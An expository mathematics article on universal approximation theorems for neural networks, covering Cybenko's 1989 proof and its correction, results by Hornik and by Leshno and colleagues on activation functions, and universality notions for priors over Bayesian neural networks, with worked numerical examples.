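# Universal approximation theorems for neural networks and for priors over neural networks

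## What does it mean for a network, or a prior over networks, to be universal?

A universal approximation theorem is a result about which functions neural networks can express. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and changing them changes the function it computes. In the late 1980s, mathematicians began to prove that networks of certain forms can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, if their size is not limited.

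Related theorems treat the adjustable numbers as random, as in Bayesian neural networks, which researchers use to get a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. This makes the network's function random too, and raises the new questions of which functions can occur and which kinds of random function a network can reproduce. The word "universal" has a different meaning in the answer to each of these questions.

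### A network with one hidden layer

The simplest network that the theorems cover is

f(x) = Σ a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), with j running from 1 to m.

The input x is a list of d numbers, say the temperature, pressure and humidity of a room. Each of the m terms in the sum comes from one hidden unit. Unit j multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the products to get w_j·x, where w_j is the list of weights. It then adds a constant b_j, its threshold, which most of the literature calls the bias, and applies the activation function σ, a fixed function of one variable that all the units share. The network multiplies each unit's result by an output weight a_j and adds up these products.

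*Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) lists the usual choices for σ. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent rises from −1 to 1. The most popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, t). It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. σ must be nonlinear, because a sum of straight lines is another straight line.

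The number m is the width of the network. Its depth is the number of hidden layers, which here is one. In a deeper network, the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A designer picks the width, the depth and σ. The remaining m(d + 2) numbers are adjustable, and "the weights" usually means all of them, including the thresholds.

### Uniform error and density

Most of the theorems measure how close a network is to a function by the uniform error, which is the largest gap between the two anywhere on the input region. This is a demanding measure because the network must be close to the function at every input. For example, suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 equals zero except for a triangular spike of height 1 and width 0.001. Its root-mean-square distance from the zero function is only about 0.018, but its uniform error is 1.

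Universal approximation theorems are modeled on a theorem about polynomials that Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885. For any continuous function on a closed interval and any tolerance ε > 0, some polynomial stays within ε of the function on the entire interval. For example, the function |x| on [−1, 1] has a corner at zero, which no polynomial has, but the parabola x² + 1/8 stays within 1/8 of it, and polynomials of higher degree get as close as one wants. The degree needed depends on the function and the tolerance, and no single degree is enough for every function.

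Mathematicians express this by saying that the polynomials are dense in the continuous functions. Fractions are dense in the real numbers in the same sense. For example, √2 is not a fraction, but there are fractions as close to it as one likes. Kidger (2021) points out in *On Neural Differential Equations* that "universal approximation" is machine learning's name for density. A family of networks is universal if, for every continuous function g on a closed bounded region and every ε > 0, the family contains a network whose uniform error from g is below ε.

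Whether networks are universal depends on the family considered as well as on the activation function σ. George Cybenko proved in 1989 that the family of one-hidden-layer networks of all widths is universal if σ is continuous and tends to 0 at −∞ and to 1 at +∞. Bandeira and colleagues stress that the proof shows only that a suitable network exists, without giving its weights or number of units.

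Networks of fixed width can fail to be universal. With one input and two ReLU units, the graph of f has at most three straight pieces. The function cos(4πx) takes the values 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1 at x = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. To stay within an error of less than 1, f would have to alternate in sign at these five points, which takes at least four pieces. So no choice of weights gives a smaller uniform error than a network that outputs zero everywhere.

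### From random weights to a random function

Ordinary training fits a network's weights to data and produces a single value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over the weights. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes how the modeller starts with a weight prior, which is a probability distribution on the weights and thresholds chosen before seeing any data. This prior usually makes the weights independent Gaussians with mean zero, more for mathematical convenience than because of any theoretical evidence in its favour.

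Each draw from the weight prior fixes all the numbers in the formula and so gives one function of x. For example, the network with one input between 0 and 1 and two ReLU units has six weights, and we can give each a standard Gaussian prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. Here are three possible draws, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Draw | a₁ | w₁ | b₁ | a₂ | w₂ | b₂ | f(0) | f(0.5) | f(1) |
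|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Valley | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Line | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.2 | −1 | −1.25 | −1.5 |

The tent rises to 0.5 at the midpoint, then falls. In the valley, one unit is active to the left of the midpoint and the other to the right, and together they give |x − 0.5|. In the line, one unit's weighted sum, including the threshold, is negative on the whole interval, so that unit outputs zero after ReLU and the network computes −1 − 0.5x.

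The resulting distribution over functions is the function prior. Alberts and Bilionis (2025), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, define a Bayesian neural network as a stochastic process, meaning a random function. They also point out that modellers have beliefs about the functions, but the map from weights to functions is so complicated that a modeller can rarely tell what a given weight prior implies about the functions.

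Marginal and joint distributions help to describe a random function f. The marginal distribution at an input, say x = 0.5, is the distribution of f(0.5) over repeated draws of f. The joint distribution at the inputs 0, 0.5 and 1 is the distribution of the triple (f(0), f(0.5), f(1)), with all three values taken from the same draw. For the two-unit network, the marginal distribution at x has mean 0 and variance 1 + x². It is not Gaussian, because each unit is inactive in half of all draws, so a quarter of the draws give exactly 0. The joint distribution also describes how values at different inputs vary together. For this network, f(0) and f(1) have a correlation of about 0.76.

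The marginal distributions of a random function at individual inputs do not determine the distribution of the whole function. For example, a horizontal line at a random Gaussian height can have the same marginal distribution at every input as a jagged curve whose heights at nearby inputs are almost unrelated. The two functions still look nothing alike.

The joint distributions at all finite sets of inputs are enough to determine a distribution on functions, provided they agree with one another. The order of the inputs must not matter, and dropping an input must leave the joint distribution of the rest unchanged. This is the Kolmogorov extension theorem, which the survey *The Neural Process Family* (2022) uses to define a distribution on functions without first defining one on weights.

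A Gaussian process is the best-known random function of this sort. Its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and it is determined by a mean function, which gives the average value at each input, and a covariance function k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) gives the popular example k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|²/(2ℓ²)), in which the length ℓ controls how fast the random functions vary. With ℓ = 0.1, the values at two inputs 0.3 apart have a correlation of about 0.01. With ℓ = 1, the correlation is 0.96. No individual weight in a network controls the shape of the function so directly. However, Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that the function prior of a one-hidden-layer network approaches a Gaussian process as the width grows and the variances of the output weights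 shrink in inverse proportion to it.

Data enter through Bayes' rule, which turns the prior into a posterior, the distribution over weights after the data have arrived:

p(w | D) = p(w) p(D | w) / p(D).

Here D stands for the data and w for all the weights. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the data if w were the true weights, and p(D) rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the tent, the valley and the line were the only possible functions, each with a prior probability of one third. A measurement at x = 0.5 gives 0.5, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25. The tent passes through this point, the valley is two standard deviations away from it, and the line is seven away. The posterior probabilities are then about 88% for the tent, 12% for the valley and practically zero for the line.

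Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and renormalizes, so any set of functions with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability. If the prior gives zero probability to a neighborhood of the true function, no amount of data will move the posterior into that neighborhood.

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who calls Bayesian neural networks "universal" could mean any of three things.

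Claim (a) is that for every continuous function g and every tolerance ε, there exist a width and a set of weights that bring the network within ε of g. The width and weights can depend on both g and ε, so a harder target or a smaller tolerance may need a wider network. This property is called density, and it doesn't involve probability.

Claim (b) is that the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of g, where a neighbourhood is the set of all functions within some uniform error ε of g. The claim concerns neighbourhoods because the probability of drawing g exactly is normally zero, just as a Gaussian random number has zero probability of being exactly 0.7. A prior has full support if the claim holds for every continuous g. The term comes from the support of a random function, which *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces of Gaussian priors* (2008) defines as the smallest closed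 set that has probability one; here that set must contain every continuous function. According to *Posterior consistency of Gaussian process prior for nonparametric binary regression*, many covariance functions give Gaussian processes with full support.

In claim (b), there is a single prior that gives the neighbourhood positive probability for every g and every ε. The modeller chooses this prior before knowing the target, as anyone about to collect data does. The probability may depend on g and ε, and it can be very small.

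The two-unit ReLU network never comes within a uniform error of 0.9 of cos(4πx), and any other fixed number of ReLU units also fails on a cosine that oscillates fast enough. One remedy is to make the width random. In *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction*, Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel (2026) first draw the width, for instance width k with probability 2^(−k), and then draw the weights for a network of that width. Width 10 comes up about once in a thousand draws and width 100 almost never, but no width has probability zero. A single prior therefore covers every level of accuracy, and it doesn't depend on the target or the number of data points.

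If the modeller may instead pick the width after seeing g and ε, the claim is much weaker and follows almost immediately from claim (a). Claim (a) gives weights for which the network is close to g. Small changes to these weights change the function only slightly, and independent Gaussian weights have a positive probability of falling in any small box around them. A theorem about a prior "of sufficient width" may be of this weaker kind, depending on whether its statement introduces the width before or after the target.

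Claim (c) is that the function prior as a whole comes close to a given stochastic process. The target is now a distribution over functions, such as the Gaussian process with ℓ = 0.1, rather than a single function. For every target process in some class and every tolerance, there exist a width and a weight prior whose random functions behave like those of the target, to within the tolerance. The modeller chooses the prior to suit the target process, just as the weights in claim (a) are chosen to suit the target function. Alberts and Bilionis, for example, build a probability density on the weights from the covariance function of the Gaussian process they want.

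Two random functions can be close in many senses, so a universality theorem for priors has to specify one. One can compare their joint distributions at finite sets of inputs, or pair each draw of the process with a draw of the network and measure the typical gap between them. *The Ridgelet Prior* (2020) bounds the root-mean-square error between a Gaussian process and a one-hidden-layer network, and the bound covers every input in a bounded region. The result applies to Gaussian processes whose mean and covariance functions are continuously differentiable, and the paper likens it to Cybenko's theorem. Neal's limit starts from the network instead of a target Gaussian process. The modeller fixes how the weights are distributed at each width, and this choice determines which Gaussian process the network approaches as the width grows.

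| Claim | What comes first | What may depend on it | What the claim guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Some weights come close | A function g and a tolerance ε | The width and the weights | Uniform error below ε |
| (b) The prior has full support | One prior | Only the size of the probability | Positive probability within ε of g, for every g and ε |
| (c) The prior imitates a process | A random function and a tolerance | The width and the weight prior | The two distributions over functions differ by less than the tolerance |

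Claim (b) implies claim (a) whenever every draw is a finite network, since a neighbourhood with positive probability cannot be empty. The other implications fail. One-hidden-layer ReLU networks of all widths together are universal, but a prior that produces only networks with two hidden units does not have full support. Full support implies very little about resemblance to a Gaussian process. If a prior with full support is altered so that 999 draws in 1,000 return the zero function, it still has full support but resembles no Gaussian process anyone would choose. A close match to a Gaussian process does not guarantee full support either, because the process itself may not have it. For example, the random horizontal line is a Gaussian process, and a prior that reproduced it exactly would give probability zero to the set of functions within 0.2 of the valley |x − 0.5|.

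## Why is one hidden layer enough?

Claim (a), that some choice of weights brings a network within any tolerance of any continuous function, is easy to check for a network with one input. A logistic unit σ(λ(x − c)), with weight λ and threshold −λc, is near 0 to the left of c and near 1 to the right. A larger λ makes the change more abrupt. With an output weight a, the unit adds a step of height a at c, so a sum of such units is a staircase.

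### A staircase for x²

A staircase with N − 1 steps can approximate x² on the interval from 0 to 1. It starts at height 1/(2N) and rises by 1/N at each point where x² = k/N, for k from 1 to N − 1. On each flat stretch, x² stays within a band of height 1/N and the staircase runs along the middle of that band, so the two are never more than 1/(2N) apart.

With N = 10 the steps are at √0.1 ≈ 0.316, √0.2 ≈ 0.447, …, √0.9 ≈ 0.949, and the heights are 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95. At x = 0.3 the staircase is at 0.05 and x² is 0.09. At x = 1 the staircase is at 0.95 and x² is 1, a gap of 0.05, and no gap is larger. The network needs nine logistic units for the steps and one more for the starting height. A unit whose weight and threshold are both 0 outputs 1/2 at every x, so with an output weight of 0.1 it contributes the constant 0.05. With λ = 100 the network's uniform error is 0.051.

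Doubling N halves the error. No staircase with N levels can have an error below 1/(2N), because each level is within e of the target only where the target's value lies in a band of height 2e, and the N bands must cover everything from 0 to 1.

Steps at equal distances along x also work, but they waste units where the function is flat. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) proves that C/ε perfect steps, rounded up, are enough for an error of ε if the slope of the function never exceeds C. The slope of x² reaches 2, so 40 evenly spaced steps are enough for an error of 0.05. The same method works for any other continuous function on the interval, with some steps going down, because the function barely changes over short enough stretches.

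### From one input to several

The staircase construction doesn't extend directly to two inputs. A steep unit now jumps along the line w·x + b = 0, which runs across the square. Subtracting two units with parallel jumps leaves a strip from edge to edge, whereas the construction needs a small box. Multiplying two crossing strips would give a box, but a one-hidden-layer network can only add its units' weighted outputs. A second hidden layer can approximate the products, and Cybenko's first proof, in a 1988 technical report, used two hidden layers.

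One way out is to write the target as a sum of functions that each vary in a single direction. The product xy looks like a function of two inputs that cannot come apart, yet

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

The product xy equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. Each square depends on one number, x + y or x − y, so a staircase function of that number can approximate it, with one steep unit for each step. On the unit square, (x + y)²/4 rises from 0 to 1, and nine steps approximate it to within 0.05. The second term, (x − y)²/4, falls from 0.25 to 0 and rises back to 0.25 as x − y goes from −1 to 1, so a staircase with three levels takes four steps and has an error of at most 0.042. With one more unit for the constants, fourteen steep units approximate xy to within 0.1 everywhere on the square.

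Most functions do not split into two such pieces. The question is whether every continuous target can be approximated closely by a finite sum of one-directional functions, all made from the same σ.

### Cybenko's proof

Cybenko (1989) showed in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* that one hidden layer is enough. The proof assumes that some continuous function cannot be approximated this way and derives a contradiction, so it does not construct a network.

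Let S be the set of all functions on the unit cube [0, 1]^d that one-hidden-layer networks with activation function σ compute, whatever their width. S is a linear subspace because adding a network with three units to one with five gives a network with eight, and multiplying the output weights by a number multiplies the function by the same number. The width must be unlimited because networks with a fixed number of units do not form a subspace, as Berzal (2026) notes in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*. The closure of S consists of all functions that members of S can approximate within any tolerance. The family is universal exactly when this closure contains every continuous function on the cube.

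Suppose the closure of S does not contain every continuous function. In ordinary space, a plane through the origin has a perpendicular vector, whose dot product with a point is 0 if the point is on the plane and non-zero otherwise. The Hahn–Banach theorem gives the counterpart for functions, a linear functional L that is 0 on the whole closure of S but not on every continuous function. A linear functional is a rule that turns each continuous function into a number and respects sums and multiples.

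The Riesz representation theorem then puts L into a concrete form, the integral

L(h) = ∫ h(x) dμ(x),

where μ is a finite signed measure. One can picture μ as positive and negative electric charge distributed over the cube. To get L(h), multiply the value of h at each point by the charge there and add up.

For example, such a charge can show that some networks cannot closely approximate x² on [0, 1]. Let σ(t) = t, so that a network with one input can only compute straight lines, and put charges of +1, −2 and +1 at x = 0, 0.5 and 1. The total for the line wx + b is b − 2(w/2 + b) + (w + b) = 0, for every w and b. The total for x² is 0 − 0.5 + 1 = 0.5. The charges have a combined size of 4, so a function within e of x² has a total within 4e of 0.5. Since a line has a total of 0, it must differ from x² by at least 1/8 somewhere on [0, 1]. The line x − 1/8 has a largest error of exactly 1/8.

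Back in the general proof, every single unit σ(w·x + b) belongs to S, so

∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(x) = 0 for all weights w and thresholds b.

Cybenko calls σ discriminatory if only the zero measure makes all these integrals vanish. For such a σ, μ has to be zero, so L is 0 on every continuous function, which contradicts the choice of L. Hence every continuous discriminatory σ gives a universal family, which is Cybenko's Theorem 1. The identity function is not discriminatory, as the three charges show. Neither is a constant function, for which Negrini (2019), in the lecture slides *Universal Approximation Theorem, G. Cybenko*, gives the example of negative charge on the left half of the interval and an equal amount of positive charge on the right.

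### Why continuous sigmoids are discriminatory

Cybenko's Lemma 1 covers every bounded sigmoidal function, meaning one that tends to 0 at −∞ and to 1 at +∞. (The lemma also asks for measurability, which any function of practical interest has.) Suppose that all the integrals above vanish for some μ. Make the units steeper by looking at σ(λ(w·x + b) + φ) for larger and larger λ. On one side of the hyperplane w·x + b = 0 the values tend to 1, on the other side they tend to 0, and on the hyperplane itself they stay at σ(φ). The values remain bounded, so the integrals converge too, and in the limit

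μ(H) + σ(φ) μ(Π) = 0,

where H is the open half-space on the positive side and Π is the hyperplane. This holds for every φ. Two choices of φ with different values of σ(φ) give two equations, and subtracting one from the other yields μ(Π) = 0 and then μ(H) = 0. So every half-space contains a total charge of zero. The charges +1, −2 and +1 already fail this test, since the half-line x > 0.25 holds −2 and +1.

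If μ had no negative part, the proof would be over, because some half-space contains the whole cube. Otherwise, positive and negative charge might cancel in every half-space. Cybenko rules this out with a Fourier transform. For any vector w, a slab between two hyperplanes perpendicular to w is the difference of two half-spaces, so it also has total charge zero. Any staircase function of w·x therefore has integral zero. Sines and cosines are limits of staircases on a bounded interval, so cos(w·x) and sin(w·x) also have integral zero. The Fourier transform of μ is then zero everywhere, and only the zero measure has that property.

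One hidden layer is enough because of the waves cos(w·x) and sin(w·x). Each varies in only one direction, as a hidden unit does, yet finite weighted sums of them can approximate every continuous function on the cube as closely as desired. Cybenko remarks that the lemma relies implicitly on this classical fact.

### The gap in Lemma 1

The proof, as printed in 1989, had an error where it passed from staircases to waves. Cybenko wrongly stated that simple functions, meaning finite sums of steps on intervals, are dense in the bounded functions on the entire real line. A staircase with finitely many steps is eventually constant, while sin t keeps oscillating between −1 and 1, so the two differ by at least 1 somewhere.

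Raymond Melton pointed this out to Cybenko in March 1992 and supplied a proof that the Fourier transform still vanishes. Cybenko (1992) published a correction of a few lines, also titled *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*. The inputs x come from a cube, so for fixed w, w·x stays in a bounded interval J, and replacing the real line with J is enough to repair the proof. The correction also credits Dahmen and Micchelli, who had used the same reduction from many dimensions to one in 1987.

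The corrected sentence is still slightly too strong. The function sin(1/t) is bounded for t between 0 and 1, but every staircase differs from it by at least 1 somewhere. The proof is still sound because the lemma uses the sentence only for sines and cosines, which are continuous.

The correction is missing from some recent papers. Mukherjee and Talukdar's survey of May 2026 repeats the original claim about the real line. Wang (2025) rediscovered the error in *A note on Cybenko's Universal Approximation Theorem*, without citing the correction, and thought it might not be easy to repair along the lines of Cybenko's argument. Wang asked whether a nonzero signed measure on the cube can assign zero to every half-space and every hyperplane, and suspected that it can.

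A nonzero signed measure μ on the cube cannot assign zero to every half-space. This follows from a theorem that Cramér and Wold proved in 1936, which says that the probabilities of all half-spaces determine a probability distribution. *A Calculus Proof of the Cramér-Wold Theorem* (Lyons and Zumbrun, 2016) proves it without Fourier transforms. To apply the theorem, we split μ into its positive and negative parts. Because μ is zero on every half-space, the two parts have equal measure on each one, including one that contains the whole cube, so they have the same total. If that total is not zero, dividing both parts by it gives two probability distributions that agree on all half-spaces. By the theorem these distributions are equal, so the two parts are equal and μ is zero.

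### What Theorems 2 and 3 guarantee

Theorem 1 and Lemma 1 together imply that one-hidden-layer networks with any continuous sigmoidal σ are universal on the unit cube, even if σ is not increasing. This result is Theorem 2, which is what most people mean by "Cybenko's theorem".

Theorem 2 does not limit the number of units or the size of the weights, and its proof relies on both being unlimited. S is a subspace only if the width is unlimited, and the steepening argument needs arbitrarily large weights because it sends λ to infinity. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would take "astronomical numbers of terms", and later theorems are more precise about how many are needed.

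The result also requires a bounded region. On the whole real line, a finite sum of sigmoids levels off to a constant at each end, so its worst-case error in approximating sin x is at least 1. Even on the cube, the approximation is usually not exact. For example, a network of logistic units is smooth, so it never equals |x − 0.5|, which has a corner.

Theorem 3 concerns classification. The cube is divided into k regions, and g(x) is the number of the region that contains x. Where g jumps from 1 to 2 at a border, the output of a continuous network has to pass through 1.5, so a uniform error below 1/2 is impossible. Cybenko gets around this with Lusin's theorem, which says that g agrees with some continuous function h outside a set of volume at most ε. Theorem 2 then gives a network within ε of h. So for every ε, some network is within ε of the correct label except on a set of volume at most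 ε.

The theorem does not determine where the errors are. They may lie near the borders between regions, but at ε = 0.001 the theorem also allows a wrongly labelled strip 0.001 wide through the middle of a region of the unit square.

For a single closed region D, Cybenko also limits where errors can occur. He approximates a continuous function that equals 1 on D and falls to 0 at distance ε from D, using a network whose error is everywhere less than 1/2. A point is classified as belonging to D if the network's output is at least 1/2. This classifies every point of D correctly, and every point at least ε away from D. Points outside D but closer than ε may be classified either way, depending on the network.

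### Three proofs in 1989

Cybenko was one of several people working on the problem. Some researchers had previously appealed to Kolmogorov's 1957 theorem, which represents every continuous function of several variables exactly using sums and functions of one variable. But some of these one-variable functions depend on the target function, whereas a network designer fixes σ in advance. Three papers published in 1989 proved approximation theorems for a fixed σ, each with a different condition on σ and a different method.

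| Paper | Reached the journal | Condition on σ | Main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funahashi | 6 May 1988 | Continuous, bounded, increasing, not constant | An integral formula, cut down to a finite sum |
| Hornik and colleagues | 16 September 1988 | Never decreasing, from 0 to 1; jumps allowed | The Stone–Weierstrass theorem and cosines |
| Cybenko | 21 October 1988 | Continuous, from 0 to 1; may go up and down | The Hahn–Banach and Riesz theorems |

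Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, started from a formula that Irie and Miyake had published the year before. The formula writes a function as an integral over all weights and thresholds, in effect a network with a continuum of hidden units. It requires an activation function with finite total area, which a sigmoid does not have, so Funahashi subtracted one shifted copy of the sigmoid from another to get a bump of finite area. Cutting off the integral at large weights and replacing it with a sum over a grid gives a finite network, with two units for each grid point.

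Berzal calls both Funahashi's proof and Cybenko's non-constructive in the choice of parameters. That seems slightly unfair to Funahashi, whose sum specifies its output weights through the Fourier transform of a smoothed version of the target. Carroll and Dickinson's *Construction of Neural Nets Using the Radon Transform* is more explicitly constructive. Its method produces a one-hidden-layer network with error bounds, but the bounds are on the mean square error, which can be small even when the network is far off in narrow regions.

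Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) took the route through waves explicitly in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*. They first allowed networks to multiply units as well as add them. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a generalization of Weierstrass's theorem on polynomials, shows that such networks are universal for any continuous σ that is not constant. With the cosine as activation function the products are unnecessary, because

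cos a · cos b = ½ cos(a + b) + ½ cos(a − b)

turns every product into a sum. It remains to make a cosine out of the units one actually has. Over a bounded interval, a few shifted copies of a curve that rises from 0 to 1 along half a cosine wave add up to a cosine, and a staircase approximates the rising curve. Hornik and colleagues space the steps by equal heights, as in the example of x². Since a staircase can consist of perfect steps, they need no continuity of σ.

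Hornik and colleagues also strengthened the result for discontinuous targets. Cybenko's Theorem 3 bounds only the volume of the set where the network errs. If the inputs are photographs, they fill a tiny part of the cube, so the network could be wrong on most of them and still satisfy the bound. Their result allows any probability distribution of the inputs. For each distribution, each measurable target and each ε, there is a network whose error exceeds ε with probability less than ε. The network depends on the distribution, so the guarantee no longer applies if the distribution changes.

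If σ actually reaches 0 and 1, a network with one hidden layer of n units can exactly match n target values at n data points. The proof picks a direction along which no two of the points coincide, then builds a staircase in that direction with one step per point. Between the points, the network takes whatever values the staircase gives.

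## Which activation functions make a network universal?

Cybenko's theorem applies to continuous activation functions that go from 0 to 1. This excludes many others, such as ReLU, which grows without limit, and the sine, which keeps oscillating. Cybenko already knew that the sine and the exponential also work, by the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. For discontinuous sigmoids, such as the hard step from 0 to 1, he proved a weaker result, in which the average error over the cube can be made small but the largest error may not be.

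In 1989, researchers knew that some activation functions make a network universal, but they had no general rule for deciding whether others do. A 1993 theorem provided one by showing that a network with one hidden layer is universal if and only if its activation function is not a polynomial.

### Bounded and not constant

Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, dropped the requirement on the shape of σ. If σ is bounded and not constant, one-hidden-layer networks can make the L^p error as small as desired. For a network f and a target g, this error is the p-th root of the mean of |f(x) − g(x)|^p over the distribution of the inputs, so p = 2 gives the root-mean-square error. The result holds for every distribution of inputs, even one that covers all of space, and for every target g with a finite mean of |g(x)|^p. If σ is also continuous, the networks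 are universal in the usual sense, with a small uniform error on any closed bounded region. Both sin(t) and sin(t)/t meet these conditions, although sin(t)/t tends to 0 at both ends.

The proof keeps Cybenko's duality argument and shows that every such σ is discriminatory. Suppose every unit has zero integral against some distribution of positive and negative charge. Hornik projects the charge onto a line and smooths it into an ordinary function h. Then σ has zero integral against h, and also against any weighted sum of shifted and stretched copies of h. If h is not zero, these sums approximate every integrable function with integral zero arbitrarily well. Only a constant σ has zero integral against all of those functions. Since σ is not constant, h is zero for every choice of line, so the charge is zero too.

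Hornik knew that some unbounded activation functions, such as the exponential, make a network universal, while others, such as polynomials, do not. He also noted that an unbounded σ works if some finite combination of its units is bounded and not constant. For ReLU, max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. Two ReLU units therefore make a continuous sigmoid, so even Cybenko's theorem is enough to prove that ReLU networks are universal. Hornik wrote that whether continuity could be dropped altogether was "still an open (and quite challenging) problem".

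### The exact condition

Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, settled the question for a very large class of functions. A function σ belongs to the class if it meets two requirements:

- It is locally bounded, meaning that on every bounded interval it stays between two finite limits, except perhaps on a set of length zero.
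- Its points of discontinuity, together with all the points that they accumulate at, form a set of length zero.

The class contains every continuous function, the hard step, and sin(1/t), which has no limit as t approaches 0. It excludes 1/t, which is unbounded near 0. It also excludes any function that jumps at every rational number, because the rationals accumulate at every real number, even though they have length zero.

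For σ in this class, one-hidden-layer networks are universal on every closed bounded region if and only if σ is not a polynomial. "Polynomial" here includes any function that agrees with a polynomial outside a set of length zero, so changing the value of t² at one point does not make its networks universal. Hornik's "not constant" must also exclude functions that are constant outside a set of length zero. For example, a σ that equals 1 at t = 0 and 0 everywhere else is not constant, but if inputs are uniformly distributed over a region, each of its networks outputs a single fixed value with probability one. For discontinuous σ, the uniform error in the theorem also excludes sets of inputs with zero volume.

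The table shows what the three theorems on uniform error settle for some common functions.

| σ(t) | Cybenko, Theorem 2 | Hornik, Theorem 2 | Leshno and colleagues, Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Universal | Universal | Universal |
| Hard step | No verdict | No verdict | Universal |
| Sine | No verdict | Universal | Universal |
| ReLU | Universal, through a difference of two units | Universal, through a difference of two units | Universal |
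| e^t | No verdict | No verdict | Universal |
| t² | No verdict | No verdict | Not universal |

The "if and only if" holds only inside the class, and some activation functions outside it also make networks universal. One is an increasing function that goes from 0 to 1 with a small jump at every rational number. The 1989 theorem of Hornik, Stinchcombe and White covers this function because the theorem allows an increasing sigmoid to have any number of jumps.

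Leshno and colleagues also give a version for the L^p error, with the same condition on σ, for inputs that have a probability density on a bounded region. It follows from the uniform version because some continuous function is close to the target in the L^p sense, and some network is uniformly close to that continuous function.

### What quadratic units can do

Polynomials fail because the degree of the network can't exceed the degree of σ. With one input and σ(t) = t², a unit computes

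a(wx + b)² = aw²x² + 2abwx + ab²,

and a sum of such units, however many, is a quadratic Ax² + Bx + C.

The quadratic closest to |x| on [−1, 1] is x² + 1/8, with a uniform error of 1/8. To prove this, consider the sum f(−1) − 4f(−0.5) + 6f(0) − 4f(0.5) + f(1), which is zero for every quadratic f and −2 for |x|. The absolute values of its coefficients add up to 16, so every quadratic must differ from |x| by at least 2/16 somewhere. With σ(t) = t², two units are enough to produce x² + 1/8, one with w = 1 and b = 0 and the other with w = 0 and b = 1. Adding more units doesn't reduce the error, because the network still computes a quadratic. The sum is also zero for every cubic, so networks with σ(t) = t³ can't get below an error of 1/8 either.

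The smallest achievable error is lower when averaged over the inputs, but it is still above zero. For inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1], the best quadratic approximation to |x| is (15x² + 3)/16, and its root-mean-square error is about 0.072.

### Why every other function works

Leshno and colleagues first reduce the problem to a single input. On a bounded region, every continuous function of several inputs is within ε/2 of some finite sum f₁(a₁·x) + … + f_k(a_k·x), in which each term varies in only one direction, like the waves in Cybenko's proof. If one-input networks can approximate each of the k terms to within ε/(2k), the total error stays below ε. The sum of these networks still has one hidden layer, because w(a_i·x) + b is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a threshold.

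Now suppose that σ has derivatives of every order. The expression

[σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)] / h

is a network with two units. As h shrinks, it tends to the derivative with respect to the weight w, which is xσ′(wx + b). Differentiating k times brings out x^k σ^(k)(wx + b), where σ^(k) is the k-th derivative of σ. At w = 0 this is x^k multiplied by the constant σ^(k)(b). Some threshold b makes the constant non-zero, since a function whose k-th derivative is zero everywhere is a polynomial. Networks can therefore approximate every power of x, and so every polynomial, and Weierstrass's theorem does the rest.

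For σ(t) = e^t and the target x², the recipe gives

(e^(hx) − 2 + e^(−hx)) / h².

This is a network of three units, the middle one with input weight 0. For h = 0.1, the output weights are 100, −200 and 100, and the uniform error on [−1, 1] is about 0.0008. For h = 0.01, the error is a hundred times smaller and the output weights are a hundred times larger. As h approaches 0, the width stays at three but the output weights grow without limit. The logistic function's second derivative is zero at t = 0, so approximating x² with it requires a different threshold, such as b = 1.

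ReLU and the hard step don't have the derivatives that this argument uses. For them the proof first smooths σ by averaging shifted copies of it:

(σ∗φ)(x) = ∫ σ(x − y) φ(y) dy,

where φ is a smooth bump that is zero outside some interval. This operation is convolution. It rounds off the corner of ReLU, and the result always has derivatives of every order. Replacing the integral with a sum over a fine grid gives a network, with one unit σ(x − y_i) for each grid point y_i. The two requirements on the class of σ ensure that the sum converges uniformly. A few short intervals cover all the discontinuities, and σ is uniformly continuous outside them. The grid cells that meet those intervals contribute little, because they are short in total and σ is bounded there.

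So networks can approximate σ∗φ for every bump φ. If at least one of these smooth functions is not a polynomial, the derivative argument applies to it, and the networks are universal.

In the remaining case, σ∗φ is a polynomial for every φ, and the proof shows that σ must then be a polynomial too. Making the bump φ narrower brings σ∗φ closer to σ, so σ is a limit of polynomials. By Weierstrass's theorem, every continuous function is such a limit, so the proof also needs a single bound on the degree of all the σ∗φ.

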